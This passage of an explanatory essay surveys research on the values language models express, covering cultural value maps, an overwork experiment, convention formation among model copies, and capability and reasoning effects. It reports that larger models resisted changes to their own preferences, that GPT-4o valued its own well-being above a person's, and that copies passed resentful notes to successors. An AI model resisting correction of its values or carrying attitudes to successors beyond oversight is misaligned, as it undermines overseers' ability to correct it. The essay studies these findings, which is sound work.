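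Developers then train their models to express particular values. Anthropic trains its model Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and *Values in the Wild* (2025) found that many of the values Claude expressed fit that description. The political scientist Andrew Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that Anthropic can change the document setting out Claude's values whenever it wants. By retraining a model, a developer could change the values of all its copies at once, for reasons unrelated to income, chance or moral insight.

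Counting sessions also overstates the number of independent cases. A thousand sessions with one model are like a thousand interviews within one copy clan. They show how consistently that model gives an answer, but not what other minds would say. Even models from rival companies are not fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text.

### The values of the rich, without the wealth

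Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten of the survey questions that researchers use to place countries on the two value axes. Two models refused to answer some of the questions, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place them. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half of the map. The positions of six of them are below.

| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression | Secular-rational |
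|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |

Self-expression is also the axis that income predicts better among nations. On the other axis, six of the ten models were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. This looks a little like the human pattern, but a model has no income, so its own wealth can't be the cause. The pattern probably arises because people in rich countries wrote much of the text and did much of the training. If so, the models' positions reflect those people's values, which wealth may or may not have shaped.

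The wealth of the country where a model was made seems to have little effect on the model's values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the World Values Survey, using 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. All the models whose answers could be compared resembled Americans more than Chinese people. Chinese models leaned toward American answers only about a tenth less than American models did. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, reduced the lean only slightly.

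The Economist ran its own test of 25 of the newest models in July 2026. Most were more secular and more self-expressive than the countries nearest to them on the map. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly all countries. An American model and a Chinese model were close together on the map. According to the investor Tunguz, these were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, which scored highest of all on self-expression.

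A model's exact position on such a map means little. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of their instructions from neutral to friendly or combative, Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. For 42 percent of the combinations of model and question, answers varied more with wording and chance than they did between models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also found serious limitations in such surveys when they tested whether a model's answers stay stable and whether its views on one issue predict its views on others. The finding that models fall on the self-expression side is much more reliable than any comparison between two models.

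To test the wealth account properly, researchers would have to change a model's circumstances and see whether its values followed. Hall and two colleagues, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, tried something close to this. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes their experiment, and Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026) relayed the results in February 2026. In 3,680 sessions, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document. They varied four things:

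- **The work.** A manager either accepted the summary quickly, with clear comments, or demanded five or six revisions without explaining what was wrong.
- **The pay.** The four workers received equal credits, or unequal ones that depended on performance, on a coin toss or on a preference for a system that a human operated.
- **The manager's manner.** The manager was either respectful or curt.
- **The threat.** Half the models learned that poor workers might be shut down and replaced.

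Each model then answered questions about politics on a seven-point scale. After the repetitive work, all three models' answers showed less faith in the system's legitimacy, and the effect was largest on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude's answers also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions. Pay and the manager's manner made no large difference. Hall and his colleagues name the work itself as the main cause, so the threat apparently didn't matter much either.

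On the wealth account, low pay or insecurity should produce farmer values, so the badly paid or threatened models should have become more accepting of authority and less keen on sharing. Instead, pay had little effect, and tedious work moved the models in the opposite direction. But the experiment is a weak test of Hanson's theory, because the credits bought nothing and each session was short, while Hanson's farmers lived for generations with a real risk of starving. The questions also left out religion and sex, which are central to his theory.

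The effect was also small, with answers moving by 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Claude's change looks larger, at 0.6, on a standardised measure that divides the change by the usual spread of answers. But if Claude moved by 0.3 points, that spread was only about half a point. The standardised effect may therefore look large mainly because Claude gives nearly the same answers every time.

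Imitation could explain the direction of the change. Human writing contains many overworked people who resent their bosses, and Hall and his colleagues accept that the models may have been playing such people. Models take on roles easily. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they moved on the cultural map when researchers assigned them an occupation. The jobs that brought models closest to Orthodox Europe were often in policing, prisons or insurance, while those that brought them closest to Protestant Europe included diplomacy, teaching and the arts. Some models in the overwork experiment also wrote things suggesting they recognised it as a test. Researchers could check the imitation theory by training a model on text without complaints about work. If tedious revisions still made it doubt the system, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

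In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for future copies of themselves, and new copies read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. Copies that read notes from the repetitive version expressed less faith in the system. Most of the notes described the work and few mentioned politics, though in one, Gemini told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". A population of digital minds could therefore keep the attitudes it formed in a hard period after conditions had improved, for as long as it kept the notes.

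### Do groups of models wander or settle?

A note from one copy to the next is a very short chain of transmission, but longer chains and larger groups can show whether habits drift at random. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli gave groups of 24 copies of a model a simple task (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five interactions, but no information about the rest of the group.

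With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 reached agreement about as fast as groups of 24. Under chance copying, the time to reach agreement grows in proportion to group size, so the larger groups should have taken about eight times as long. This is strong evidence that chance copying was not the cause. Once a group agreed on a letter, it kept using it.

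Some letters won much more often than others, whereas equally attractive letters should have won equally often. Suppose there are only two letters and each group has a 90 percent chance of settling on the first. Two separate groups will then settle on the same letter 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50 percent if both letters were equally likely to win. So groups that have no contact can develop the same habit even if neither letter is better.

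The cause was hard to see in a single copy. In the experiments with two letters, copies with no record of earlier interactions chose each letter about equally often. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. A difference between the letters appeared only later. In one case, copies that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85 percent of the time, while copies that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Repeated interactions turned this small asymmetry into agreement on M. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that coordination can strengthen, create or reverse a model's bias, depending on the size of the group. Tests of one digital mind, or of a small trial population, might therefore poorly predict what a large population would do.

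A few copies could change a group's established habit. When Ashery and colleagues added enough copies that always chose the other letter, the whole group switched. Fewer were needed to replace a letter that groups seldom settled on than one they usually settled on. Values would probably change in the same way under pressure to conform.

But the results probably apply better to manners and norms than to beliefs about what is right, because the game rewarded copies for matching and the only reason to prefer either letter was that others used it. Training could also explain why separate groups settled on the same letter. Every member of a group was a copy of the same model, with the same quirks, and the favourite letter differed from model to model.

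Researchers have also studied what models pass on to their successors. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes chains in which each model rewrites a text and passes it to the next. It uses the concept of an "attractor", a point that texts or ideas move towards as people pass them on, from research on human culture.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found such a pull in models trained over ten generations, each on text the previous generation wrote. Differences between runs shrank by more than half, from 0.042 to 0.019 on a scale where zero means no difference. All the runs moved toward the same plain style, with regular word endings and fewer kinds of sentence. At the estimated rate, 95 percent of the change would be complete by generation 17. Filtering the text for quality halved the rate, so the same change would take about 33 generations.

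These experiments measured grammar, not values, and the shared end point again probably came from what the original model had learned. If moral views behaved the same way, a population of models that learned from one another would slowly lose its unusual opinions and settle near the views its initial training had made easiest to produce. That would be evidence against a random walk, but not against drift in Hanson's sense, since those views could still be harmful.

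### Do more capable models agree more?

The progress account makes agreement more interesting, because good judges of a question should tend to reach the same answer. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model to choose between many pairs of these, then estimated an average value μ and a variance σ² for each outcome. On their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

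P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If x is worth one point more than y and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

More capable models, as measured by a broad test of knowledge, made more consistent choices. The largest ones preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1 percent of cases. More capable models also had more similar values, even when they came from different developers. They were more opposed to gaining power by force, which could be cited as evidence of moral progress.

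Some of the values Mazeika and colleagues found don't look like progress. They estimated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. People who want to learn about ethics should welcome changes that correct their mistakes, but the experiment offered the models only reversals of their preferences, not corrections.

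In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) doubt that a model has one set of values. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models while varying the task around each choice, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a post on Reddit. The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed about the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change that large would turn the ten American lives in GPT-4o's trade-off into four or 25.

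Greater capability didn't make the models steadier either. In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked them to compare countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the task significantly affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices in 33 of 60 comparisons, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's in only 15. A defender of progress could reply that many of these questions have no right answer. The models' broad moral priorities did remain stable, and the defender could argue that those matter more than exact trades.

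Models from different developers often agree, but not always. *CCD-Bench* (2025) asked 17 models to choose between responses to cultural conflicts, where each response was typical of a different region. Every model chose the Nordic response most often. Perhaps the Nordic countries have found good ways to handle such conflicts, or perhaps people who write in English tend to admire those countries. The Economist found larger disagreements on questions where developers or governments have strong views. For instance, Grok denied that stricter gun control would make Americans safer, and only the Chinese model rejected Taiwan's independence.

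Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converge because their training data overlaps. Larger models learn more from that data, so they should become more alike whether or not the views in it are true. Similarly, we would expect 23 students who had studied the same textbook to give similar answers, and the best students to agree most, even if the textbook were wrong.

Researchers could run a better test by training a series of increasingly capable models like Talkie on text from before 1931, then asking them about colonial rule, racial segregation and the position of women. If the more capable models moved toward later views without having read the later arguments, that would be real evidence for moral progress. It wouldn't be conclusive, because critics of all these practices were already publishing before 1931, and a more capable model might just be better at finding their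 arguments. But if the models only became better at defending the majority views of 1930, that would seriously weaken the progress account.

### Does more thinking change their answers?

Many models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare a model's quick judgements with its considered ones. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) made this comparison for five of the newest models on 100 moral scenarios. Reasoning changed the share of answers that a model attributed to any one ethical theory by at most five percentage points. DeepSeek moved toward utilitarianism, while Claude, Gemini and Qwen hardly moved. Each test was repeated only three times, so even these differences could be due to chance. The results show no sign that reflection brings different models closer together.

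Thinking may have more effect on whether models follow the moral judgements they already make. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied two models that judged an action wrong but sometimes chose it anyway. They chose it less often after considering what was at stake than after an unrelated task of the same length. These choices fell by a little over a quarter in OLMo-3 and by about 70 percent in Llama 3.1. Merely naming the relevant moral rule produced about a third of the effect in OLMo-3. The result resembles a person acting better after pausing to think, but it isn't moral discovery, because the study compared the models' choices with judgements they already made.

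Those judgements could also be wrong, and more reasoning doesn't guarantee better ones. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models on moral arguments that the models themselves had rewarded, and found that they became more decisive but easier to influence. In one trained version, every additional 100 words of reasoning went with 48 percent higher odds of accepting the user's way of describing a situation, which is the difference between a 50 percent chance and about a 60 percent chance. The model showed no clear link before this training. Longer reasoning may not have caused the agreement, because some situations may invite both. Still, a population of minds that rewarded one another for persuasive arguments could become surer of its values without improving them.

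A few hundred words of reasoning are also a poor substitute for the thousands of subjective years that an em might spend on ethics. A model that reaches a better answer usually loses it when the session ends, unless someone saves a note or uses the answer in training. Whoever decides which answers to keep therefore influences the next model's values more than the earlier model's reflection does.
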